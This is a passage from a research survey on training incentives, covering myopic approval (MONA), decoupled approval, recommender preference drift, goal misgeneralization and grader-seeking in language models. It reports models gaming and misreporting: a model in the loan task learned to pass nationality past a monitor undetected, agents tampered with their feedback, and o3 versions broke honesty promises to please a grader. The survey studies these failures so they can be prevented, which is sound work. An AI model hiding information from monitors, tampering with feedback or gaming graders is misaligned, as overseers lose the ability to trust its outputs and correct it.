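where the first term is the immediate reward and the second is an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later. A path-specific objective drops effects that pass through a chosen part of the world, whereas this objective drops effects that pass through later steps, whatever part of the world they involve. Its incentive theorem leaves the agent with no control incentive on later states and rewards. The agent does keep an incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by making its plan look better than it is.

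The theorem assumes a diagram in which the approval doesn't depend on what happens after the action. The researchers tested this assumption with a task in which a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reviews invented loan applications. The model first rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the first step. The applications are designed so that nationality predicts the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time.

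With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to pass information about nationality to the second step without alerting the monitor. Its decisions became more accurate than was possible without that information. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its performance dropped sharply. Models trained with the one-step objective on the same rewards reached about the best accuracy possible without nationality, and the same change did not affect their performance.

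The researchers then replaced the model's rating of the summary, which had served as the approval for the first step, with the result of a decision made by a frozen copy of the decision-maker after it was given the summary. The hidden use of nationality came back, even though the optimisation was still myopic. Because the frozen copy did not learn, the agent could no longer coordinate with its future self, but the agent could still write summaries that led the copy to the rewarded decision. In the diagram, the approval now lay downstream of the second step, so the path that the objective was supposed to cut ran through the approval instead.

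This is the clearest experimental evidence that a score can bring back an incentive that the stated objective excludes, but it comes from one two-step task, and the path runs within a single episode rather than between runs. In a further analysis, ordinary training first produced a trick that requires little coordination between the steps, and only later a better one that requires more. A frozen partner may therefore be enough for the easier trick.

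*MONA* ranks ways of approving an agent's action by how much they depend on outcomes. At the safe end, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after the action. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues. Next, the overseer carries out the rest of the task in a simulator, or lets the agent do so. At the far end, the overseer waits for the real outcome, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add in a post about the work that approval must not include step-by-step rewards reverse-engineered from outcomes. In the comments, Shah makes an exception for the literal immediate result of a click or command, which seems safe to show the overseer and would prevent silly mistakes.

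Avoiding real outcomes isn't enough to keep the delicate state out of the training score, though. The paper considers an overseer who consults a prediction market. Traders might notice hidden information in a loan summary, foresee that it will lead to a high reward, and bid up the approval without anyone telling the overseer why. The forecast would then include the benefit of the trick before any outcome had occurred.

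A theorem in the paper's appendix shows that if the approval equals the future reward that an optimal policy would expect after the action, the myopic agent learns a policy that is optimal for the original long-term problem. The paper presents this as proof that its method can perform well. But by the same theorem, if the original reward favours a harmful plan, approval that perfectly predicts that reward favours the plan too. The method's safety comes from overseers approving of what they understand and consider good, rather than simply forecasting the measured reward. An editor who approves posts based on accurate predictions of clicks will approve posts that make readers angry if anger leads to clicks.

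Little evidence exists yet about overseers between these extremes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approvals learned from data in a small grid world. The agent should push one box into a hole, but it can earn more by blocking the camera that watches the hole and pushing in two. In data released with the original paper, ordinary reinforcement learning did this in 91.5% of episodes and the myopic method never did. Heath's best learned approval also produced no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under exact approval.

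Heath suggests that the agent was undertrained. The tests used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations ran only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has few opportunities to cheat. The approval was also the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of cheating, so it penalised cheating directly, which overseers can't do when they don't know what to look for. Heath did not test approvals based on simulated outcomes, the kind that failed in the loan task.

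### Decoupled approval

Another way to keep an action's effects out of its own score is to rate an action that the agent did not carry out. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that can corrupt the feedback they learn from, such as an assistant that makes its user easier to please. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, called the query. The algorithm updates the policy using only that rating.

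Let *δ*(*s*, *k*) be the supervisor's true approval of the query *k* in state *s*, and let *c* be the amount by which the action that the agent carried out has shifted the rating. The average update is

E[(*δ*(*s*, *k*) + *c*) ∇ log *π*(*k* | *s*)] = E[*δ*(*s*, *k*) ∇ log *π*(*k* | *s*)] + E[*c*] × E[∇ log *π*(*k* | *s*)].

The product splits this way because the agent draws the query independently of the action that produced *c*. The last factor is zero for the same reason that an inherited cooperation had no average effect on REINFORCE. The corruption therefore makes the updates noisier, but their average is the same as it would be with honest ratings.

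For example, suppose that useful work deserves a rating of 1 and pressing a button deserves 0, but that pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating. If the agent learns from ratings of the action it carried out, pressing gets 10 and working gets 1. With decoupled approval, if the agent presses the button with probability *q*, the average rating is 1 + 10*q* for working and 10*q* for pressing, so working stays ahead by 1 however often the agent presses.

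Uesato and colleagues also prove that a version of Q-learning converges to the right ranking of actions if it corrects for how often the agent asks about each action. In one case they describe, the same algorithm with the same feedback converges to tampering without this correction. As with the stored data in the prisoner's dilemma, the feedback alone does not determine what the algorithm optimises.

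The guarantees rest on two strong assumptions. The supervisor's approval must be accurate and account for long-term consequences, and corruption must add the same amount to the rating of every query. The authors accept that the second assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action raises its own rating more than the ratings of other actions. Suppose the button adds 10 only to ratings of button-pressing. Pressing then averages 10*q* and working gets 1, so training discourages pressing when *q* is below 10% and encourages it above that. The authors suspect that the method can still work if such actions are rare enough at every step, as it does in this example when *q* is below 10%.

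Unfortunately, changes in opinion are likely to be of this kind. A recommender that wins readers over to a political party raises their ratings of that party's posts, not of all posts equally. Farquhar and colleagues classify decoupled approval as a policy baseline in which the default policy is the agent's own, sampled separately. Because of the separate sampling, no single action can affect its own baseline, but the policy as a whole still does. A habit that is already common can therefore keep producing the conditions in which it scores well.

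Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional game where an agent collects apples. Its feedback passes through physical blocks that the agent can push around, which changes the number it receives. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than a fixed amount:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
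|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning on approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning on decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient on approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient on decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on incorruptible rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row could gain nothing by moving the blocks, yet it disturbed them in 6% of episodes. The agent trained with the decoupled policy gradient did so equally often, so its remaining tampering looks accidental rather than the result of an incentive. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from optimising approval one step at a time, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. Without decoupling, agents that optimised approval this way didn't go out of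 their way to reach the blocks but used them when they happened to be nearby. The agent with the detector eventually learned to get around it.

These are averages over two training runs for most methods. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it was much more accurate than designers could expect from a human supervisor judging actions that nobody carried out.

Decoupling also protects only the update, because the shift *c* cancels when the algorithm compares queries in the same state but not when an outer loop compares learners. In the first button example, a learner that always presses the button receives ratings of 10, and one that always works receives ratings of 1. Population-based training that ranked them by these ratings would replace the working learner with a copy of the button-pressing one, although the gradient updates favour working on average. The outer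 loop would need a separate measure of performance that the learners cannot corrupt.

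## Preference drift with and without an incentive

A simulated news recommender provides the closest thing to a direct test of a path-specific score under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues built it to test whether an outer loop would make a recommender change its users more. Farquhar and colleagues later reused it to test whether a path-specific score would undo that effect. Users' tastes drifted in both studies, whatever the score, so it is hard to tell how much of the drift resulted from selection during training.

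### The simulated recommender

The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type *x* has a loyalty *g*(*x*), which determines how often users of that type visit, and an interest *W*(*x*, *y*) in each article type *y*. At each step a user arrives, and the recommender puts one article, *ŷ*, at the top of the page. The user then clicks an article, most probably one that interests them. Afterwards, two things change:

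- *g*(*x*) rises by 0.03 × *W*(*x*, *ŷ*).
- *W*(*x*, *ŷ*) rises by 0.003, and the simulation rescales the ten interests of that user type so that their squares add up to 1.

The loyalty rule represents self-selection, in which people return to services that suit them. The interest rule represents the illusory truth effect, in which exposure to a claim makes it seem more credible. Because of the rescaling, growing interest in one topic reduces interest in the others.

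These rules change tastes without any learning. Suppose a user type is equally interested in all ten topics, with each interest at about 0.32. If a recommender shows it the same topic 500 times, its interest in that topic rises to about 0.95 and each of the other nine falls to about 0.10.

The recommender is a small neural network that learns by gradient descent to predict which article a user will click. It chooses the article for the top of the page at random, with probabilities proportional to its predictions. In this version, the user's click depends on their interests and not on the top article, so a recommendation can improve accuracy only by changing later visits. The gradient steps treat each click as fixed, much as a stop-gradient does, so they don't reward the network for having made a user more predictable.

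The outer loop can supply that credit. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 learners, each in its own copy of the simulation with the same initial users. Every ten steps, population-based training ranked the learners by their accuracy on real clicks and replaced the worst with copies of the best. It did not change the learning rate or other settings. The researchers ran 20 trials with this outer loop and 20 without it, using the same random seeds.

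### Faster learning or selection for drift

With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner. Their users' interests changed faster and ended up further from where they started, and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single user type typically made up nearly the whole audience. Krueger and colleagues stress that the setup itself produces some drift, and that their result concerns the drift beyond that.

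But a recommender's greater accuracy might itself cause more drift, so they plotted drift against accuracy. At low accuracy, population-based training was associated with less drift than ordinary training. It was associated with more drift only when accuracy was above 60%. They interpret this as evidence that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

That comparison is useful, but it doesn't rule out two effects of timing. The averages cover all time steps, and learners in the population reached any given accuracy earlier, so at low accuracy they had spent less time changing their users. Once accuracy levelled off, they would have spent more steps near peak accuracy while their users kept drifting. The crossover at 60% could reflect these timing effects as well as selection for drift.

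Accuracy also depends partly on drift. Users are easier to predict once their tastes have narrowed, so a recommender whose users have changed in this way may be as accurate as one that has learned more about its users.

Readers also can't check the size of the effect from the published formulas. These turn interests into click probabilities with a softmax, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the interest. With ten interests whose squares add up to 1, even a user's favourite topic gets at most about 24% of the clicks, so no recommender could predict 60% of them. The experiments must have used a sharper rule for clicks or another measure of accuracy.

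The direction of the result seems fairly robust. It held for other rates of change, as long as the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests. Krueger and colleagues conjecture that interests have to change slowly enough for the outer loop to exploit the change.

### A baseline score in the outer loop

Farquhar and colleagues treated interests as the delicate state and loyalty as something the recommender may influence, because they considered it fair for a service to win loyal users by serving them well. In their version, the recommender makes ten recommendations at each step. A user clicks the recommended article with a probability equal to their interest in it, and the recommender earns 1 for each click. Training lasted 2,000 steps, again with 20 copies of the simulation and an outer loop that ran every ten steps, and they repeated the experiment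 with 100 random seeds.

They compared ordinary population-based training with three versions in which the outer loop computed its score from baseline interests:

| Baseline | Interests that the outer loop's score uses |
|---|---|
| Fixed state | those from the start of training |
| Policy | those that would have developed, in simulation, if a recommender had chosen articles uniformly at random |
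| State | those from a rule by which each user type's favourite topic grows slightly at every step |

All three reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully and, as intended, the change in loyalty stayed about the same. Computing the baseline score added less than 15% to training time.

Since loyalty was not part of the delicate state, the recommender could still gain by attracting predictable users, which Krueger and colleagues had counted as cheating. The baseline score removes only the gain from making those users' tastes more predictable, so designers choose which of the two effects to address when they choose the delicate state.

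Users' preferences still drifted, however. A recommender that chose articles at random and learned nothing also changed its users' interests somewhat. The trained recommenders changed them more, because tastes shift faster when users see the same topic repeatedly, and an accurate recommender keeps showing people what they like. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the simulation is unstable, by which they mean that behaviour can harm the delicate state even when it isn't aimed at it.

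### What the inner loop learned from

Farquhar and colleagues describe the baseline only for the score that population-based training uses. They write that the system updates its recommendations by gradient descent in the inner loop, but they mention no baseline there. The gradient steps presumably still used observed clicks, which came from users whose tastes had already changed.

If so, the experiment tests a path-specific outer loop around an ordinary inner one. Only the outer loop's score differed between the versions, so the reduction in drift suggests that ranking learners by real clicks had been increasing drift. But the experiment doesn't show what happens when both loops use the path-specific score, or whether the inner loop contributes to the remaining drift.

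When the inner loop learns from observed clicks, users' real tastes can also affect the baseline score through the network's parameters. Recommendations change tastes, the changed tastes produce the clicks that the network learns from, and the outer loop then scores that network on the original tastes. For example, users might start out liking sport slightly more than politics. A learner that happens to show them a lot of sport strengthens that taste, which makes their clicks more one-sided and their preference easier to learn. It soon recommends sport reliably and scores well, because users originally preferred sport too. A learner that happens to show them a lot of politics may lead them to prefer politics and then learn to recommend it, which lowers its baseline score.

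The outer loop could therefore favour drift towards the original favourites and penalise drift away from them, even though the score's formula holds tastes fixed. Proposition 1 doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover how a learner changes when it trains on the results of its decisions. Loyalty might have a similar effect, since users' real tastes affect which of them return. To prevent this, the designers would have to recompute loyalty, as well as clicks, from the baseline interests.

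Drift may have fallen because the baseline score removed a reason to change tastes, or because it added pressure to keep the network suited to the old ones. The results are compatible with any mixture of the two.

### Context swapping in the recommender

Context swapping worked well in the unit tests but failed here in both papers, in slightly different ways. Krueger and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on drift when combined with population-based training, and that it mainly hampered learning when there was no outer loop. They consider the method unsuitable for this environment because the copies diverge, so the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another.

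In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, context swapping looked effective at first because the swapped recommenders learned more slowly and so caused less drift. Later, they became more accurate than the others and caused more drift. The proposed explanation is that moving between copies acts as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting the quirks of one set of users and so helps it predict users in general.

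The two accounts are fairly compatible. Growing differences between the copies make the task harder at first, and experience with many different copies may help later. The papers' simulations also differ in how users click and in the number of recommendations per step, which might explain why only one paper found a late gain in accuracy.

Context swapping may have kept learners from benefiting from their own influence even in the later stages of Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, while drift increased for a different reason. Someone who looked only at the final change in tastes would conclude that the method had strengthened the incentive.

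### Drift without any selection

Other models of users show how little is needed for tastes to move. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's tastes *p* and an item *q* as arrows of length 1. The user's affinity for the item is the product *p*·*q*, which runs from −1 to 1. After each recommendation, the tastes become

*p* + *η*(*p*·*q*)*q*,

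rescaled to length 1, where *η* sets how impressionable the user is. People thus move towards items they like and away from items they dislike.

Dean and Morgenstern prove that when a recommender shows a user the same item forever, the user's tastes converge to that item if they initially liked it at all, and to its exact opposite if they disliked it. With *η* = 0.1, their formula implies that an affinity of 0.3 grows to about 0.90 after 20 recommendations. This recommender has no training score and learns nothing, yet the user ends up delighted and with very different tastes. Maximising ratings is nearly trivial in this model, because the recommender only has to find one item the user mildly likes and repeat it.

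Keeping a user's preferences stable takes more work. Dean and Morgenstern show how to choose a mix of items that leaves preferences approximately unchanged, but the recommender needs a sufficiently varied catalogue and must know or learn the user's initial preferences. A path-specific objective gives it no incentive to do this.

How far tastes drift also depends on the users. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user who clicks on everything ends up at a weighted average of their original opinion and the recommended one. A user who clicks less and less over time eventually returns to their original opinion. Two groups of users could therefore drift by very different amounts under the same recommender, even though its incentives are the same for both.

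Carey uses the term "impact incentive" for influence on a variable, whether or not it serves a purpose. A variable has an impact incentive if every optimal policy leaves it more than a set distance from where some baseline policy would have left it. A graph admits one only if the decision affects both the variable and the utility, but the two effects may follow separate paths. A path-specific objective separates the paths without removing either effect, so it rules out a control incentive on users' tastes but still admits an impact incentive. Carey's example is a set of persuasive videos that users would rather click on even before the videos persuade them of anything.

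### When the delicate state correlates with the score

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue that such influence can be systematic and can defeat the purpose of the cut. They imagine a mobile game whose matchmaking algorithm is meant to increase spending. It matches new players against stronger opponents with expensive weapons, and the losers conclude that they need the same weapons. The designers want to stop the algorithm from distorting players' rankings of the weapons, so they have it predict purchases from each player's original ranking.

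Suppose the algorithm is choosing between an opponent with a plain longsword and one with a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. Here the cut removes the incentive to promote the expensive sword, because players learn from either match that swords are useful, and by their original ranking they would buy the cheaper one.

If the expensive weapon is a mace instead of a sword, players who lose to it come to overrate maces, but they also learn how to use one. The distorted ranking and the new skill always occur together in the data, so a model in which the ranking causes purchases and a model in which the skill causes them both fit perfectly. If the algorithm has learned the second model, restoring the original ranking doesn't change its predictions, and it keeps matching players with mace-wielders.

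Researchers who had developed the cut agreed about side effects. They had renamed their concept "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than that, because the agent can learn to "behave as if it was specifically manipulating" the variable.

Armstrong is right about the mace, but that case is more than a side effect. The predicted purchases include the benefit of the distorted ranking, which is credited to skill, so the training score no longer matches the path-specific objective and training would select for the influence. The recommender simulation avoids this problem because its designers can read the interests directly instead of inferring them from correlated data.

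An agent can still influence users systematically when its score is computed correctly. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post imagines an agent that lines up five posts in advance, each linking to the next. Users follow a link to a cat post half the time. They follow a link to a panda post only 40% of the time, but anyone who does becomes fond of pandas and follows every later panda link. Five panda posts bring an average of 2 clicks, and five cat posts about 0.97. If the score ignores the new fondness for pandas, the panda posts count for only about 0.66 clicks, so the agent shows cats.

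If we change the 40% to 60%, the panda posts are worth about 1.38 even when the score ignores the change in taste. The agent now shows pandas and its users grow fond of them, as they would if it were trying to bring that about. Farquhar and colleagues give a more harmful example, in which the content that most interests a user, given their current views, would also radicalise them. They call for more research on such "incentivized side-effects".

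The recommender simulation builds in this correlation. At the start of training, before any tastes have changed, showing a user their favourite topic earns the most clicks on average, whether the score uses real interests or any of the baselines. Showing that topic also strengthens the user's taste for it. We should therefore expect drift under a path-specific score even if no part of training selects for drift.

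### An experiment to separate the causes

Whether influence counts as a side effect can depend on what we regard as the agent. Carey considers a Q-learner in a task with two time steps. Changing the next state is a means to reward if the agent is the whole learner, but a side effect if the agent is only the part that picks the action with the highest estimated value. The physical system is the same either way, and its influence may be just as finely tuned to the reward. In the recommender, a network might change users' tastes only as a side effect of predicting clicks, while the outer loop keeps that network because it changed their tastes.

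An experiment can avoid arguments about labels by changing what each loop uses for training. The simplest design has four versions of the recommender, because the score in each of the two loops can come from either real clicks or baseline interests. When the inner loop uses baseline interests, the simulator also draws the network's training clicks from them, while users still respond to what they actually see.

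| Inner loop | Outer loop | What could add drift beyond accurate recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| real clicks | real clicks | selection by the outer loop, and a network that follows changing tastes |
| real clicks | baseline | a network that follows changing tastes, including its effect on the baseline score |
| baseline | real clicks | selection by the outer loop |
| baseline | baseline | nothing, if the baseline is independent of the learner |

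Farquhar and colleagues' main comparison appears to be between the top two rows. Krueger and colleagues compared the top row with learners that had no outer loop. The versions with a baseline in the inner loop remain untested.

The design also needs two recommenders that don't learn. One chooses content at random, to measure how much any content changes these users. The other shows each user type its original favourite with a fixed probability, which the experimenters can set to match the accuracy of any trained version. This second recommender measures how much drift accurate recommendation causes when nothing has selected for drift.

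*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a suitable measure of preference drift, the distance between the preferences expected under a policy and those expected under a reference policy at the same time. When preferences are hidden, as with real people, it suggests comparing users' choices from a fixed set of options instead. The experimenters should compare recommenders after the same number of recommendations. They should measure accuracy against users' original tastes rather than their current ones, because drift itself makes users easier to predict.

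Different causes would then leave different patterns:

| Result at equal accuracy | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| All four versions drift as much as the fixed recommender | a side effect of accurate recommendation |
| Real clicks in the outer loop add drift, whichever score the inner loop uses | renewed selection by the outer loop |
| Real clicks in the inner loop add drift, whichever score the outer loop uses | a network that follows changing tastes, or gradient updates that reward changing them |
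| Real clicks in the outer loop add drift only if the inner loop uses them too | selection among networks that have already adapted to changed users |

If users' preferences drift no more with the trained versions than with the random recommender, then even accuracy contributes little to the drift, and users' response to content in general explains it.

If the inner loop produces extra drift, finding the cause would take a further test. The experimenters could record how users' tastes changed in one run and replay those changes to a new learner whose recommendations affect no one. If the new learner makes similar recommendations, the original was probably following its users' tastes, since the new one cannot gain by changing them. This is the result to expect if the argument about one-run updates is right, because changing a user's taste brings a benefit only on later visits. If the new learner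 does not promote the topics that had made users more predictable, the gradient updates were probably rewarding the original for influencing its users.

The outer loop needs a similar check, since copying networks between groups of users could affect drift even without selection. Another set of runs should copy learners equally often but choose them at random. If extra drift appears only when the outer loop ranks learners by real clicks, that would be good evidence of renewed selection.

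If the version with baselines in both loops still produces more preference drift than a fixed recommender of equal accuracy, the experimenters should look for a leak in the baseline, such as loyalty that still depends on real tastes. If they find none, the network may have learned to favour changed tastes even though neither loop rewarded it.

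## Goals a policy can learn although training does not reward them

Suppose the designers have cut the score correctly at every level, so that influencing the delicate state does not raise the score in any gradient step, in any ranking of learners, or in the company's choice of which version to keep. The last premise of the safety argument can still fail, because the score depends only on behaviour. If two policies with different goals earn the same score, the score does not lead training to favour either one.

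The earlier agent lines up five posts about cats or pandas. Suppose that users follow a link to either animal half the time, but that anyone who sees a panda becomes fond of pandas and follows every later panda link. With the effect of this change in taste removed from the score, five cat posts and five panda posts both score about 0.97 clicks. An agent whose goal is to make users fond of pandas, perhaps because it was once trained on real clicks, can show pandas every time and get 2.5 real clicks. Training on the modified score would never correct this choice, because the choice does not lower that score. If users who were not yet fond of pandas followed panda links only 49% of the time, the choice would lower the score by about 0.04 clicks, and training would push against it weakly.

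### Selected for or not selected against

In Carlsmith's gold-coin example, a model earns reward for the coins it collects in ten minutes, but learns the goal of collecting coins over all time. If the model never has to choose between coins now and coins later during training, this goal leads to the same behaviour and the same reward as a goal limited to the ten minutes. Training might produce the longer-term goal, for example because it is simpler.

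Carlsmith accepts that one could then say that training "selects for" the longer goal. But no update responds to the later coins, and a model that ignored them would get just as much reward. In the unit tests, by contrast, the outer loop ranked learners by a score that included the later benefit of cooperating.

Training works against the longer goal where the two goals conflict. A model that spends its ten minutes digging a mine for next week collects fewer coins now, so the updates make digging less likely. The longer goal may still remain, because training doesn't remove every imperfection. Likewise, a cut score discourages influence only to the extent that the influence lowers the score. With a permanent baseline, an agent that barges loses its whole reward of 1, so training strongly discourages barging.

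Training can even make an unrewarded goal more common. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a language model as a mixture of fixed policies. The model follows policy *i* with probability *wᵢ*, which is proportional to the exponential of an adjustable number *ηᵢ*. If policy *i* earns *rᵢ* on average and the whole mixture earns *r̄*, gradient ascent changes *ηᵢ* at the rate

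*wᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *r̄*).

Because of the factor *wᵢ*, the more common of two equally good policies grows faster. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the policies with the highest reward displace the rest, and that the more common of two such policies keeps extending its lead.

Suppose a recommender starts as a mixture of three policies. One picks good posts and also steers users' politics (20%), one picks equally good posts without steering (10%), and one picks useless posts (70%). On the cut score they earn 1, 1 and 0. Solving the equation shows that when the useless policy has shrunk to about 7%, the steering policy has grown to 80% and the harmless one only to 13%. The ratio of steering to harmless has risen from 2:1 to 6:1, although steering added nothing to the score. If the two policies had swapped starting shares, the harmless one would have gained the same advantage. Someone who saw only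 the rise in steering could easily conclude that the score still rewarded it.

### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one that training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) distinguishes it from a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible. The researchers gave the first demonstrations with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end.

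The reward in CoinRun was correct, but the agent failed because running right and reaching the coin had always earned the same reward. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that automatic methods of choosing training levels can also help, by favouring situations in which the two goals require different actions. For a delicate state, designers would need training situations in which influencing that state lowers the cut score.

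An agent can also come to value something that was only a means to reward during training. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to open chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Influence on users could become a goal in the same way. A recommender that first trains on real clicks may learn to change users' tastes to get more clicks, and keep doing so after the company switches to a path-specific score.

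Brown and Young (2026) studied this kind of switch in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained 96 of them again with a new target. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They then had every agent choose between two objects, for each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24.

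The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to give every object a single score for that agent. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Training had not required this consistency. After the second stage of training, agents also kept valuing features of their first target, even if the new target lacked them. These were small networks in simple mazes, but the result suggests that training on a new target does not automatically erase preferences learned from an old one.

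### Experiments on language models

Barzdukas and colleagues tested their mixture idea by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answered questions labelled "A" and refused those labelled "B", while Bob did the reverse. The questions were otherwise identical. After fine-tuning, the model chose each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers on 480 prompts, all with label A.

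Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. Accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero because training had favoured Alice, who refuses B questions, even though no update had punished the model for answering them.

In another version, the labels were years, and three planted policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026. The researchers trained the model on questions from 2025 and then on questions from 2026. Each time, the model moved to the policy with the later cutoff. None of the planted policies answered 2027 questions, and the model's accuracy on them stayed at zero. Both experiments show that a model can succeed in training and behave very differently elsewhere, but they don't show that ordinary training creates such policies.

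In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models want high marks from their grader even though nobody deliberately gave them that goal. A model with this goal behaves just like one that wants to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each model on invented documents, giving the copies opposite claims about what the grader prefers.

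They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and completing its work:

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader supposedly rewards completion | Breaks it if the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

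Sensitivity to the grader also increased on average across 14 coding tests. In separate experiments, training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's supposed preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The models thus applied what they had learned to preferences that the researchers had made up. This is good evidence that training can teach a general goal of pleasing the grader, but it doesn't show that the models have goals for what happens after a run ends. Whether such a model would try to change a delicate state, such as users' opinions, would depend largely on how it believes it is graded. It has no reason to change those opinions if it knows that they don't affect its score, but it may change them, even when the cut is perfect, if it wrongly believes that the grader counts real clicks.

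In a follow-up post, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, the researchers add that they cannot tell from their results whether a model seeks high marks for their own sake or as a means to some later goal. They think the first better describes current models.

Other studies find unrewarded tendencies without identifying a lasting goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a key influenced an agent in a grid world even when there was no door to open. The researchers only prompted this agent, so the tendency did not come from training on the task. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses models that behave badly in many areas after fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour, such as giving harmful advice.

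For this reason, *MONA* includes a caveat that its one-step objective removes reinforcement learning's incentive for harmful plans that take several steps, but does not guarantee that the policy won't carry them out. If developers succeed in giving a model a character, that character may have its own reasons to carry out such plans.

### The case against unrewarded goals

Rohin Shah, who worked on *MONA* and leads AGI safety at Google DeepMind, thinks models could learn ambitious long-range goals but does not consider this the default. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he expected developers to run reinforcement learning on tasks lasting a week or a month at most. He argued that the natural prediction is that models learn to seek reward over that period, but said he knew of no argument that rules out generalization to longer goals.

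One reason to agree with Carlsmith is that pursuing goals training does not reward takes effort away from the task. He imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem and instead writes a letter urging the world to solve it within a century. Training would penalise the letter. Milder forms of the same goal also waste effort on results that do not affect training updates. *MONA* similarly suggests that opaque strategies probably have extra disadvantages, so an agent that gains nothing from them is unlikely to learn them.

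A goal that training does not reward needs some special cause. One possible cause is that a model with a long-term goal might behave well in training to protect that goal, and so score higher. But gradient descent works through tiny changes, each of which has to improve the score. Carlsmith doubts that a tiny change to the brain of a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family could make him devote himself to the distant future. He doesn't consider this decisive, because intuitions about what tiny changes can do in a network with so many parameters are unreliable.

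Carlsmith also gives reasons to expect such goals. It may take a special cause to limit how far ahead a goal extends. A model that has the goal of solving a maths problem in five minutes may still have that goal when the time is up. It may also measure time in words or simulated steps, so a limit learned in training would not correspond to a fixed period in the outside world. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers it worryingly likely that even reward-seeking models would respond to distant incentives, such as a hostile country's promise to reward them later.

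The argument that a policy won't learn unrewarded goals is weaker for goals about a delicate state, such as a user's mood, than for goals about the distant future. Influencing users doesn't require a long-range plan, since a recommender can change someone's mood within a single visit. It can also have almost no effect on the recommender's score, because a large catalogue will contain many posts with almost equal scores. Earlier training on real clicks could easily cause the policy to learn such a goal. None of these experiments used a path-specific score, so we cannot infer from them how often such goals would arise under one. But the risk should be highest where influence barely lowers the score and an earlier stage of training rewarded it.

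### A test for a learned goal

If a recommender with baseline scores in both loops still changes users' tastes more than its accuracy explains, the cause could be a leak in the score or a learned goal. Stopping all training and watching the recommender wouldn't show which, because a policy that learned from a leak may keep the same behavior after the leak has closed.

The experimenters should instead retrain the recommender from the same starting parameters, with every route from influence to selection closed. They would leave the baseline in both loops, start each run with the same saved users, and use the baseline score to choose which version to keep. If the extra influence disappears, a leak was probably responsible. If it persists when no selection step can depend on it, a leak cannot be the explanation.

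Any influence that remains could still be a side effect. The experimenters could check this by changing which action produces the influence without changing any score. With a language model, they could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method and teach one copy that panda posts make users fond of the animal, and the other that cat posts do. Both copies would also have to learn that the grader ignores this fondness. Otherwise, a model whose only goal is a high score might pick whichever posts it expects to bring more clicks.

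| Explanation | Extra influence after retraining without a leak | Choices when beliefs about the effect change |
|---|---|---|
| Leak in the score | disappears | stay the same |
| Side effect | persists | stay the same |
| Learned goal of influencing users | persists | follow the supposed influence |

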